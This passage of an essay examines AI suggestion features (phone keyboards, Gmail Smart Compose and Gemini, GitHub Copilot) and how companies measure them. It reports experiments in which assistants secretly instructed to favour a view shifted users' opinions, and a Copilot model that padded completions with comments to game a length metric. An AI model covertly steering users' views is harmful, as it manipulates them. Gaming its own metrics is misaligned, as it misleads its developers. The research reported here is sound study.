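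Real keyboards fall between these levels. Roy and colleagues measured the accuracy of Apple's built-in system at 0.55 with one suggestion and 0.69 with three. Language models have improved a lot since then, but even an excellent model cannot reliably predict whether someone will suggest Thursday or Friday, so an accuracy of 0.9 is probably out of reach for ordinary messages.

Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, suggest that higher accuracy can hurt performance. Their simulated typists did best at 60 to 70 percent, because with more accurate suggestions they relied on the bar too much and more of their checks failed. That finding needs testing on people, since Roy's human participants typed fastest at 0.9. The simulated typists also became more efficient when the keyboard gave priority to longer words, which save more keystrokes per tap. This result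 fits the worked example better.

Besides trying to type faster, people use the bar to check spelling or to insert capitals and apostrophes that are awkward to type. Some find it less effort. In Roy's experiment, satisfaction rose with accuracy, and Quinn and Zhai's participants preferred the suggestions that slowed them down. People may be wrong about how much time they save, but they can reasonably prefer an easier way of typing to a slightly faster one. The bar is also visible, does nothing unless someone taps it and takes almost no effort to refuse. It is a light pattern for most users, even if it slows them by a few words a minute.

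### People who find typing or spelling hard

Engineers originally developed word prediction for people with disabilities, and it should help most when each keystroke is slow. In the worked example, someone who needs a second for each key saves 3.5 seconds on the word, even after checking the suggestions three times.

Roy and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Heidi Koester and Simon Levine, who found that word prediction slowed people with spinal cord injuries, even when they typed with a stick held in the mouth. Looking through the list took more time than the skipped keystrokes saved. Prediction has since improved, and later results are better. Jacob Wobbrock and Brad Myers found a significant benefit for people who entered text with a trackball. Keith Trnka and others compared two prediction algorithms and found that the better one increased typing speed. Participants used 93.6 percent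 of the savings it offered, against 78.2 percent for the simpler one.

Letter and word prediction also helps people who type with their eyes. In the experiments described in *Enhancing Hybrid Eye Typing Interfaces with Word and Letter Prediction* (2023), it increased typing speed, though people needed a good deal of practice. After ten sessions, two groups reached 6.17 and 7.35 words a minute. At that pace, each character takes about two seconds, so glancing at a suggestion takes little time by comparison.

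For people who struggle with spelling, speed may matter less than getting the word right. Everway's *Word prediction supports writing when spelling and typing are a challenge* reports that word prediction increased spelling accuracy by 67 to 93 percent, but Everway sells such software. In a more independent study, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write emails with up to six suggested phrases at a time. Non-native speakers benefited more than native speakers from having several to choose from.

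An average over all users can therefore hide large differences between them. A company that removed word prediction because it slows the typical typist would take it from the people who need it most, even though the typical typist can already ignore it.

### What Google counted

Gboard suggests searches as well as words. If someone types "Let's eat at Charlie's", it may offer to search the web for restaurants of that name. Accepting could save the user from switching apps, but it also sends another search to Google, which earns money from advertisements beside search results. *Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google trained a model to decide when these suggestions should appear. Gboard then had more than a billion installs.

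An existing model matched what people typed against a stored list of people, places and things, and picked the most promising search. The keyboard recorded each suggestion it displayed and labeled it "clicked" or "ignored". Google then trained a second model on these labels to predict how likely a person was to click. The second model used the first model's score, the day and hour, and how often that person had seen and clicked suggestions before, overall and in each category. If the predicted probability was too low, the keyboard hid the suggestion.

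Google trained the model on people's phones, mostly at night, when the phones were idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Each phone adjusted the model using its own records and sent back only the adjustment. Google's server then averaged the adjustments from about 100 phones at a time. This method, called federated learning, let Google learn from people's behavior without collecting what they typed.

Google tested the models on live users and compared the results with those of the old system, which had no second model. Yang and colleagues do not give the share of suggestions shown for the two later models, but readers can calculate it from the other columns.

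| Version | Suggestions still shown | Clicks kept | Change in click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, looser threshold | 67% | 77% | +15% |
| First model, stricter threshold | 24% | 32% | +34% |
| Second model | About 50% | 63% | +26% |
| Third model | About 54% | 82% | +51% |

Suppose people had originally clicked 100 of every 10,000 suggestions. This rate is invented, because Yang and colleagues published only relative changes. The third model would show about 5,400 of the 10,000 and get 82 clicks. Showing the other 4,600 would have brought only 18 more.

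This was almost certainly an improvement for users, who saw far fewer suggestions they were unlikely to want. The choice of metric made it possible, because every version in the table reduced total clicks and a team targeting total clicks would have rejected them all. The model also learned from refusals, so someone who kept ignoring suggestions would probably see fewer without having to find a setting, whereas Clippy kept offering the same help.

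The click rate is still a poor measure of how much people benefited. Someone who deliberately clicked a suggestion may not have found the search helpful, or might have searched anyway. When people ignored a suggestion, the training data did not distinguish between those who had not noticed it, those who had lost half a second reading it, and those who were glad of the reminder but did not need to tap.

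Google's model used the probability of a click to estimate the probability that a user wants help. Yang and colleagues did not report measuring the benefits and harms that Horvitz's rule also requires. They chose thresholds based on the click rate and the number of impressions and clicks that would remain. A more informative experiment would hide all search suggestions from a random group of users and compare their typing speed, completed searches and satisfaction with everyone else's. It could still show that the suggestions help. Companies that judge code-completion tools by their acceptance rate face the same problem.

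### Assistants on the keyboard

Microsoft can also use its phone keyboard, SwiftKey, to promote its search engine, Bing. Windows Latest's *Microsoft SwiftKey Android's Bing deep search sends you away from Google* (2024) describes a feature that took people to Bing. Microsoft had already added a Bing button with an AI chatbot to the toolbar above SwiftKey's keys in 2023.

Many users complained about the button in app-store reviews. Microsoft soon let Android users drag it off the toolbar, according to OnMSFT's *Latest SwiftKey for Android update lets users change the position*. Within days, Microsoft also gave iPhone users a switch to hide it, OnMSFT reported. The button later became a button for Copilot, Microsoft's brand of AI assistants.

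Microsoft has since removed Copilot from SwiftKey, along with Compose, a feature for drafting text. Its support site recommends the separate Copilot app and says an improved Compose is on the way. People who liked having these features in the keyboard now have to copy text between apps, but nobody has to remove an unwanted button. SwiftKey still has Editor, which proofreads the user's text. On some phones, Google's Gboard also has tools that proofread or rephrase existing text.

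For years, many Samsung owners could not completely remove SwiftKey because it came preinstalled on their phones. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Galaxy phones are finally letting users remove this longtime Microsoft app* (2026) reported that people with One UI 9 software could uninstall it. Some newer Samsung phones no longer include it.

A physical key is harder to remove. In 2024, manufacturers began selling Windows laptops with a key that opens Copilot. On some models it replaced the right Ctrl key, and on others the context menu key, which opens the same menu as a right-click. Microsoft acknowledges in *Understand updates to the Copilot key on Windows devices* that the change caused difficulties for people who rely on those keys for shortcuts or for assistive technology such as screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users.

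Someone who reaches for right Ctrl out of habit opens Copilot instead. If a company counted launches, these accidents would look like demand for the assistant, as would the misplaced clicks beside "Undo" in the earlier example. The key's label is accurate, and people who never used the old keys lose little, but those who relied on them lost a useful function that Windows had no setting to restore for two years. For those users, the design meets both of Caragay and colleagues' conditions for a dark pattern, because the key does not do what they expect and the difference benefits Microsoft to their detriment.

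The key's purpose is also less clear. Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals Windows 11's Copilot key may hurt your productivity* (2026) argues that the key made some sense when Copilot was closely integrated into Windows, but that people can now open the assistant in several other ways, including from the taskbar.

Microsoft has promised to update Windows 11 before the end of 2026 so that people can make the Copilot key act as the right Ctrl key or the context menu key. Thurrott's *You’ll Soon Be Able to Remap the Copilot Key* reports that the option will be in Windows' keyboard settings and that Microsoft has warned about some key combinations after the change. At the end of July, Mercer (2026), in *How to Remap the Copilot Key Back to Right-Click*, still recommended workarounds such as PowerToys, a set of free Microsoft utilities that users install separately. A test version of Windows also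 contains a hidden option that makes the key do nothing, according to *Change App Copilot Key on Keyboard or Win+C Opens in Windows 11*, a guide on a Windows users' forum.

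## Suggested sentences in email and documents

A phone keyboard usually suggests one word at a time, but Gmail's Smart Compose can suggest the rest of a sentence. The suggestion appears in grey after the cursor, and the writer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. Newer tools in Gmail and Google Docs use Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to draft or rewrite a whole message. A longer suggestion can save more typing, but it is also more likely to differ from what the writer was about to say.

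### How Smart Compose finishes a sentence

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, describe the original system. Google trained a neural network on most of a collection of about 8 billion English messages written by Gmail users. It first removed greetings, sign-offs and quoted text, and replaced names, phone numbers and rare words with placeholders. The system then produces a completion in four steps:

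1. At almost every keystroke, Gmail sends the text so far to a Google server. The server also uses the subject line, the email that the user is answering, the date and time, and the user's regional settings. These help it choose between "Good morning" and "Good evening", or "behavior" and "behaviour".
2. The network estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. The server keeps the likeliest few, extends each of them by another word, and again keeps only the best candidates.
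3. A candidate is complete when it reaches the end of the sentence or a maximum length.
4. The server scores the complete candidates. Gmail shows the best one if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise shows nothing.

The whole process had to take less than 60 milliseconds for nine out of ten requests, because a response that takes more than about a tenth of a second doesn't feel instant.

The score has to correct for length. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long phrase almost always looks less likely than a short one. In its simplest form, the correction averages over the words:

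**score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n**

Here *n* is the number of words, and each *p* is the probability of one word given everything before it. As an invented example, suppose the three words of a phrase have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole phrase has a probability of only 0.36, but its score is equivalent to 0.71 per word. It would therefore rank above a one-word suggestion with a probability of 0.65, although the single word is much more likely to be exactly what the writer intended.

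Smart Compose shows no suggestion when its best candidate scores below a threshold. Horvitz's rule would base that threshold on what users gain and lose. Google instead chose how often suggestions should appear and set the threshold to produce that frequency. The chosen frequency may have been good for users, but Chen and colleagues do not explain how Google chose it.

### What Google measured

Before trying a model on users, Google tested it on emails that people had already written. The main measure, called ExactMatch, was the share of suggestions that matched the writer's next words exactly. One of the faster models matched 85 percent of the time when it suggested a single word, 52 percent for two words, 40 percent for three and 32 percent for five. A larger model of a different type reached 44 percent for five words, but it took about four times as long per suggestion, so Google chose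 a faster one.

Once Smart Compose was running, Google also tracked its click-through rate, which is in effect the rate at which users accept suggestions. Blending the general model with a small one trained on each user's sent mail raised that rate by about 6 percent and ExactMatch by 10 percent. In one test account, after "Will this work for sm", the general model suggested "all group?", while the blended model suggested "artcompose?", completing a name that the account's owner evidently used a lot.

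Smart Compose saved users more than a billion characters of typing a week, or about 55,000 hours at five characters a second. But Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, so the average saving was about two thirds of a character per person per week. Many of those people wrote little or used languages that Smart Compose did not yet cover, so regular writers of English must have saved more. These figures also leave out the time people spent reading suggestions. Chen and colleagues report no experiment comparing people with and without the feature, and no measure of whether the emails changed.

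### Handing over the whole message

With Smart Compose, the writer has already started the sentence and usually has some idea of how it should end, so they can check the grey suggestion against that idea at a glance. "Help me write", Gmail's Gemini drafting tool, turns an instruction, such as a request for a polite thank-you after an interview, into a complete email. The writer must then judge whether the draft is good enough, possibly without having worked out what they would have said themselves.

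The drafting tool is less intrusive in one respect, because it writes only when asked. Gemini's summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews, appear automatically at the top of long email threads. Like Smart Compose, they are easy to skip, but a reader who relies on one may miss a message it left out.

In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) propose a compromise for people revising a text. One design highlights places where an edit might help. Another has the writer enter the assistant's proposed revision through predictive text instead of receiving it finished. They argue that this keeps writers thinking and in control. But this approach loses much of the speed that attracts people to drafting tools, so a company that judges its tools by how much text they produce has little reason to adopt it.

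### What is on by default, and how to turn it off

Google (2026) announced on 10 November that it was extending thread summaries and a basic version of "Help me write" to all adult users of Workspace, its package of office software for organizations. Personal accounts already had them. Both features are on by default if Gmail's "smart features" setting is on. Users and their organization's administrators can turn them off.

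Turning off Gemini in Gmail is more complicated than the announcement suggests. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found no switch that removes only Gemini. Users have to turn off a broader group of features, and several of these groups overlap.

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Gemini in Gmail, Smart Compose, Smart Reply (short suggested answers), the Primary, Social and Promotions tabs, and cards showing travel and package details |
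| Smart features in Google Workspace | Gemini's drafts and summaries across Workspace, including Docs, and personalized search |
| Smart features in other Google products | The use of Workspace content in Maps, Wallet, Assistant and the Gemini app |

The last two rows come mostly from 9to5Google. Ellis treats turning off either of the first two settings as enough to disable Gemini in Gmail, while Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* tells readers to turn off both. With the Gmail setting off, the Gemini icon stays in the inbox but returns an error when someone sends it a message.

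The Workspace setting ties the AI tools in Google Docs to those in other apps. Kenney (2026) notes in *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account* that people can disable Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Drive together, but must change Chrome and Google Photos separately. This makes it harder to use Gemini in one Workspace app but not another. In June, Hawkins (2026) complained in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion* that people who wanted Gemini in Docs and Sheets had to accept it in Gmail too.

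One reasonable explanation for the grouping is that the settings control how Google may use the contents of people's mail and files, and inbox sorting, sentence completion and summaries all use those contents. Someone who objects to that use may well want to stop all of it. But plenty of people object only to the summaries. According to Binghamton University's *Turn Off Google Workspace Smart Features*, Google already has separate switches for Smart Compose and Smart Reply. It could add one for summaries.

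For people who want a sorted inbox without AI summaries, this grouping is an obstructive dark pattern. Gmail sorted mail into tabs long before Gemini existed, and losing them is a harsh penalty for declining a new feature. Google benefits because some people will keep Gemini to avoid losing the tabs. The summaries themselves, by contrast, are visible and easy to ignore, and many people with long threads to read will be glad of them.

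Defaults also vary by region, and smart features are turned off by default in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Japan. According to an older Google help page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, if an organization in Europe or Japan has not chosen a setting, Gmail shows its users a pop-up asking them to choose. These regional differences give Google unusually good evidence about what people want. If 80 percent of Americans had the features on and only 30 percent of Europeans turned them on when asked (both numbers are invented), much of the American usage would probably reflect the default rather than a preference.

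Even the separate tools don't all follow the same rules. Gemini's Proofread tool suggests more concise wording and changes to sentence structure. thenote.app's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail*, a repost of a Google notice, says that Proofread is on by default and that users can turn it off but administrators can't. Customers get generous limits during a promotional period, after which Google may restrict use. This is an ordinary free trial, but usage during it will show little about whether people would pay for the tool.

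### What suggestions do to the text

The caption experiment by Arnold and colleagues found that word suggestions made writing shorter and more predictable. It also tested whether a confidence threshold like Smart Compose's prevents this. Each of 109 people wrote 12 captions on a phone keyboard: four without suggestions, four with suggestions always visible, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model was confident, which was about half the time. A word counted as predictable if it was among the keyboard's three guesses before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard showed those guesses.

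| Suggestions | Words per caption | Unpredictable words | Captions with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visible | 14.6 | 6.7 | 73 of 436 |
| Visible when confident | 13.4 | 5.8 | 27 of 436 |
| Always visible | 13.9 | 5.6 | 24 of 436 |

The threshold hardly helped, as people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption in both versions with suggestions than without suggestions. The researchers think some writers skipped words. For example, someone about to write "on a green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested after "a", taps it, and leaves out "green". Others may have used a common word instead of a precise one, such as "man" instead of "hitter". Another analysis suggested that the missing words included adjectives, especially colors, but the researchers thought of it only after seeing the data.

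Leaving out a word like "green" does little harm in most emails, and the suggestions cut the share of captions with typos from 17 percent to about 6 percent. The keyboard had no autocorrect, so the benefit would be smaller on a normal phone. Arnold and colleagues also warn against assuming that commercial products have effects of the same size.

Predictable writing is a bigger problem when the predictions fit some writers better than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally specific subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians'. They also moved the Indian participants towards Western styles, in both how they wrote and what they wrote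 about. The paper illustrates this with a sentence about the writer's favorite celebrity that ends with Sylvester Stallone.

An acceptance rate would miss much of this, because it counts an Indian writer who accepts a Western phrase the same as an American who was going to write it anyway. Smart Compose's personal model could help by favoring each writer's own phrases, but the sent mail of people who have used suggestions for years will already contain some of the software's phrases.

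### What suggestions do to the writer's opinions

Suggestions can influence more than wording. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant much like Smart Compose. It showed suggested text in grey about a second and a half after they stopped typing, and they could accept it word by word.

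The assistant used OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The researchers gave it hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, with half of the assistant's users in each group. They added another instruction just before the writer's latest sentence because the model otherwise tended to follow the view the writer had already expressed.

Sentences by people whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as sentences by the unassisted group. The assistant that opposed social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. Each assistant shifted the average opinion in the posts by about half a standard deviation.

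In a survey after the writing task, 45 percent of participants with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the hostile one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. Both effects are small by the usual conventions, but they came from a few minutes of writing.

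Laziness explains some of the change in the posts, since the effect was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it was still substantial among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves. The assistant also does not seem to have gradually won people over with good arguments, because the posts already differed in the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

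Only 10 percent of participants who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant, so comparisons with the unassisted group mix the effect of the bias with the effect of having an assistant at all. However, the two groups with biased assistants moved in opposite directions, which simply having an assistant cannot explain.

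The result has held up so far. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that the team found the same thing when it repeated the experiment with a second topic. A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. It had two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

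The new study also found that views shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, Scientific American reports. The theory that people talk themselves into an opinion by accepting sentences that express it doesn't easily explain this. But PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that writing with the assistant changed people's views more than reading the text did, so something about the writing itself seems to matter. Perhaps a suggestion is harder to dismiss when it arrives while someone is still deciding what to say.

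The researchers also found that warnings did not solve the problem. They warned some people before the writing task and told others about the bias afterwards, using messages based on those in real AI products. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes a passage from the paper reporting that neither kind of message significantly reduced the shift. The messages may have had an effect too small to detect, but a line of small print telling people that AI can be biased is clearly not enough to make a suggestion feature open in the way a light pattern requires.

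These experiments used assistants that were deliberately given strong opinions on questions where many people are undecided. An ordinary email assistant is much less one-sided, and most emails are about things like when to meet. But participants used the assistant once, while Gmail users may see suggestions every day for years. Nobody knows whether small effects add up over that time or fade within an hour.

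### Does an accepted sentence show a benefit?

There is a good case for these features because they save people some typing, reduce mistakes and make writing less tiring. In the caption experiment, participants rated mental and physical effort about one point lower on a seven-point scale when they had suggestions. When asked which keyboard was most helpful for accuracy, detail and speed, they chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times, the one with confident suggestions 101 times and the one without any 20 times. They preferred suggestions even though these had made their captions shorter, and they may not have missed the extra words.

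Suggestions probably help people writing in a second language most. In Buschek and colleagues' email experiment, these writers gained more than native speakers from a choice of phrases. They often want a stock phrase, since someone who is unsure how English speakers end a business email would rather sound conventional than original. An assistant that can draft the whole email helps even more, because it can also get the tone right.

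An accepted suggestion is only weak evidence that the writer benefited. In one example from *Gmail Smart Compose*, someone answering "Do you want tea?" types "Y" and the system suggests "es please". Accepting this saves a few keystrokes if the writer meant to say exactly that. But a writer who meant to say "Yes, but I have to leave at four" may also accept it and leave out the useful part, and Gmail would record the same acceptance in both cases.

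ExactMatch makes it possible to estimate how often this happens. Suppose Gmail shows 100 five-word suggestions and 32 of them match what people would have written, as in Google's test. If people accept 45 (an invented number), at least 13 of the accepted suggestions differ from what they would have written. The true number could be higher, because people may reject some suggestions that match. A rise in the acceptance rate could therefore mean that the model has become better at predicting what people would write, or that people have become more willing to accept different wording.

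Some of those 13 replacements will be improvements. A suggestion can supply a word that the writer was struggling to find, or remind them to thank someone. Google could tell improvements from losses by hiding suggestions in some messages at random and later asking the writers whether each email expressed what they meant. It could also count how often people edit or delete a suggestion after accepting it. The amount of editing would be especially informative for full drafts by Gemini, although a lightly edited draft may be either very good or barely read.

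Smart Compose serves users well in routine messages. Accepting a suggestion takes one key, ignoring it takes none, and little depends on the exact wording. An acceptance is much weaker evidence that the suggestion helped when someone is writing a reference, a complaint or an argument about politics, because most of the work is in choosing the words.

### Influence and manipulation

Mor Naaman, a co-author of the opinion studies, calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That description fits the experiments, in which researchers picked a conclusion and hid the instructions that steered people towards it, but not a suggestion that leans one way because the training data did. A model trained on billions of emails will favor common phrases and assumptions without anyone having chosen them.

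Unintended influence can still be harmful, and at Gmail's scale even a slight bias reaches many people. But it is not a dark pattern if the company gains nothing from it. It would become one if a company instructed its assistant to promote a product or policy without telling users. Jakesch and colleagues warn that companies could sell this kind of influence, as search engines and social networks sell advertising. Their experiment needed only a few lines of hidden text, so the technical obstacle is small.

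The hardest cases fall between dark and light patterns, when a company discovers an accidental bias and has to decide whether to fix it. Google's Smart Compose suggested "Did you want to meet him" when a tester wrote about meeting an investor the following week, but "her" when the meeting was with a nurse. Google then removed all suggestions containing gendered pronouns, including the many that would have been correct.

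## Code completion and the acceptance rate

GitHub Copilot completes code roughly as Smart Compose completes email. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022. For years it judged Copilot largely by its acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. Programming leaves unusually detailed records, so researchers have been able to compare this rate with how productive programmers feel, how long their tasks take and how much finished software they produce.

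### How Copilot completes code

When a programmer pauses, Copilot sends the nearby code to a language model. As in Smart Compose, the model's suggestion appears in grey, and pressing Tab accepts it. The suggestion may complete the current line or run to a dozen lines.

For example, someone writing in Python might type `def average(prices):` to begin a piece of code that averages a list of prices. Copilot could suggest `return sum(prices) / len(prices)`, which divides the total by the number of prices. This works unless the list is empty, in which case the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. A mistake like this can be harder to notice than a wrong word in an email, which is usually obvious to its writer.

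### What the acceptance rate counts

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,047 users of a free preview of Copilot for four weeks. The researchers, who all worked at GitHub, also checked what happened to suggestions after users accepted them.

| Stage | Average per developer |
|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 |
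| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted, and at most lightly edited ten minutes later | 382 |
| Accepted, and identical ten minutes later | 241 |

Developers accepted 504 of 1,872 suggestions, an acceptance rate of 27 percent. Within ten minutes, they had deleted or heavily rewritten about a quarter of the accepted suggestions, and fewer than half remained unchanged.

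The same developers had rated their agreement with 12 statements in a survey that GitHub emailed to 17,420 people. The statements included that Copilot helped them finish tasks faster and that it made coding less frustrating. Ziegler and colleagues averaged the answers into a productivity score and compared it with usage metrics. The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.24 gives about 0.06, so the acceptance rate accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in how productive people felt.

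The researchers had expected surviving code to be a better guide, but the share of accepted suggestions that remained identical after ten minutes did not correlate with the productivity score. They explain that a rough suggestion can be a useful template, while a perfect but obvious one saves only a few keystrokes. People who like Copilot may also both accept more suggestions and rate it more highly, in which case the correlation between acceptance rate and the score would be weak evidence about productivity.

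Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the acceptance rate was good enough for coarse monitoring, but advised against using it as the only criterion of quality. GitHub was less careful in its marketing. *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) advertised a 6 percent relative improvement in the acceptance rate as adding to developers' productivity gains. An improvement of that size would raise a 27 percent acceptance rate to less than 29 percent.

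### Shorter suggestions and deleted code

One reason for that advice was that a company can raise the acceptance rate by cutting every suggestion in half. Suppose Copilot shows 100 suggestions and a programmer accepts 27. It then shows only the first half of each, and offers the second half if the programmer accepts the first. The 27 good suggestions now count as 54 acceptances, while the 73 bad ones still count as one rejection each. The rate rises from 27 percent to 54/127, or 43 percent, and the programmer ends up with the same code.

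Something similar seems to have happened at GitHub without anyone planning it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. Developers complained that such suggestions did not meet their needs. GitHub now also counts "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. With a newer model, this figure rose by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent.

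Counting retained characters removes the reward for splitting suggestions and for offering code that people accept and then delete, but it favors longer suggestions. An early version of GitHub's new model learned to write overlong completions padded with comments (notes that the computer ignores), and GitHub had to penalize unnecessary comments. Programmers may well leave such comments in place because deleting them is a chore. To address this, GitHub watched several metrics at once and tested whether the suggested code runs, which is harder to fake.

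### The time it takes to check

None of these metrics includes the time people spend reading suggestions. To measure that time, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers work on a task with Copilot for up to 20 minutes. Right afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their screen and labeled what they had been doing in each short segment.

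Checking suggestions took 22.4 percent of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14 percent. In total, programmers spent 51.5 percent of the session dealing with Copilot, which included checking suggestions, waiting for them, correcting them and writing comments to prompt better ones. They might still have needed longer without Copilot, but the study had no unaided group for comparison.

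The recordings also showed that programmers often pressed Tab without having approved the suggestion. They sometimes accepted code so they could read it with the editor's color highlighting, or to see which line Copilot would propose next. They later edited 53 percent of these suggestions, compared with 18 percent of those they had checked before accepting.

Counting the time users spend checking changes the conclusion about the halved suggestions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each check takes 4 seconds regardless of length and each accepted full-length suggestion saves 20 seconds of typing and thinking.

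| | Full suggestions | Halved suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 27% | 43% |
| Time saved by accepted code | 540 seconds | 540 seconds |
| Time spent checking | 400 seconds | 508 seconds |
| Net time saved | 140 seconds | 32 seconds |

Hiding poor suggestions, on the other hand, raises the acceptance rate and saves programmers time checking them. Mozannar and colleagues proposed suppressing suggestions while a programmer is still writing a comment to prompt Copilot. Companies have since trained their models to make fewer suggestions. GitHub did this with "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code, after developers complained of seeing too many. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, did the same with its completions. The table treats all of GitHub's and Cursor's figures as changes relative to the previous version. The last column multiplies the first two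 changes together.

| Version | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot edits, April 2025 | +18% | +10% | +30% |
| Copilot edits, May 2025 | −19% | +23% | No change |
| Copilot edits, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor completions, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The April version raised the acceptance rate the least, but it was the only one that led people to accept many more suggestions. The other three gave programmers about as many suggestions they wanted and far fewer they didn't. This reduction in distraction is a real benefit, and GitHub also found that people hid suggestions less often. But a 23 percent increase in the acceptance rate does not mean that programmers got 23 percent more help.

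### Feeling faster and being faster

In GitHub's best-known experiment on speed, 95 developers built a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished about 55 percent faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that this became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, and that every later study of a broader population found a lower one. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment with 24 people that found no significant gain in speed, although the participants clearly preferred working with Copilot.

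The gap between preference and speed was widest in a trial that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tools went beyond completion to include chat and agents, which carry out programming tasks from an instruction. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the data were compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster (Dubach, 2026).

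METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, did not find that slowdown. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. Others refused to take part at all, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Agents also made it harder to time tasks, because developers worked on something else while they waited.

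The developers' reluctance is some evidence that they found AI useful. It doesn't show how useful AI was, because the developers in the first trial were also convinced, mistakenly, that AI was helping. A survey asking whether Copilot makes people more productive, like the one GitHub used to validate the acceptance rate, could produce the same error.

### More code and a little more software

Later studies use records of completed work, which are less subjective. Many count pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before they are merged into the shared code. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers' own work across 43 weeks. In the weeks when they used Copilot most, engineers completed 40.5 percent more pull requests than in weeks without it, for the same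 measured effort. The researchers work for Microsoft, and engineers may use Copilot most in weeks when their tasks suit it.

*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) found no clear rise in productivity among developers with disabilities after Copilot became widely available.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Goodhart's law is an obvious risk here, because anyone can double the count by splitting each change in two. Across the 802 developers in the records, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

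Splitting work into smaller pull requests doesn't explain the increase. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the additional pull requests were disproportionately new features and bug fixes. Each developer's output also began to rise when they started using AI, and changed little at the date of the order. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it. The company was also a favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

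The reviewers' workload doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed dropped from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer dropped from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but that measure can miss code that works today and is hard to maintain next year. The company's official measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, could not have shown any of this.

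In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to software that users can install. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a finished version of the software.

| Increase after adopting | Commits | Releases |
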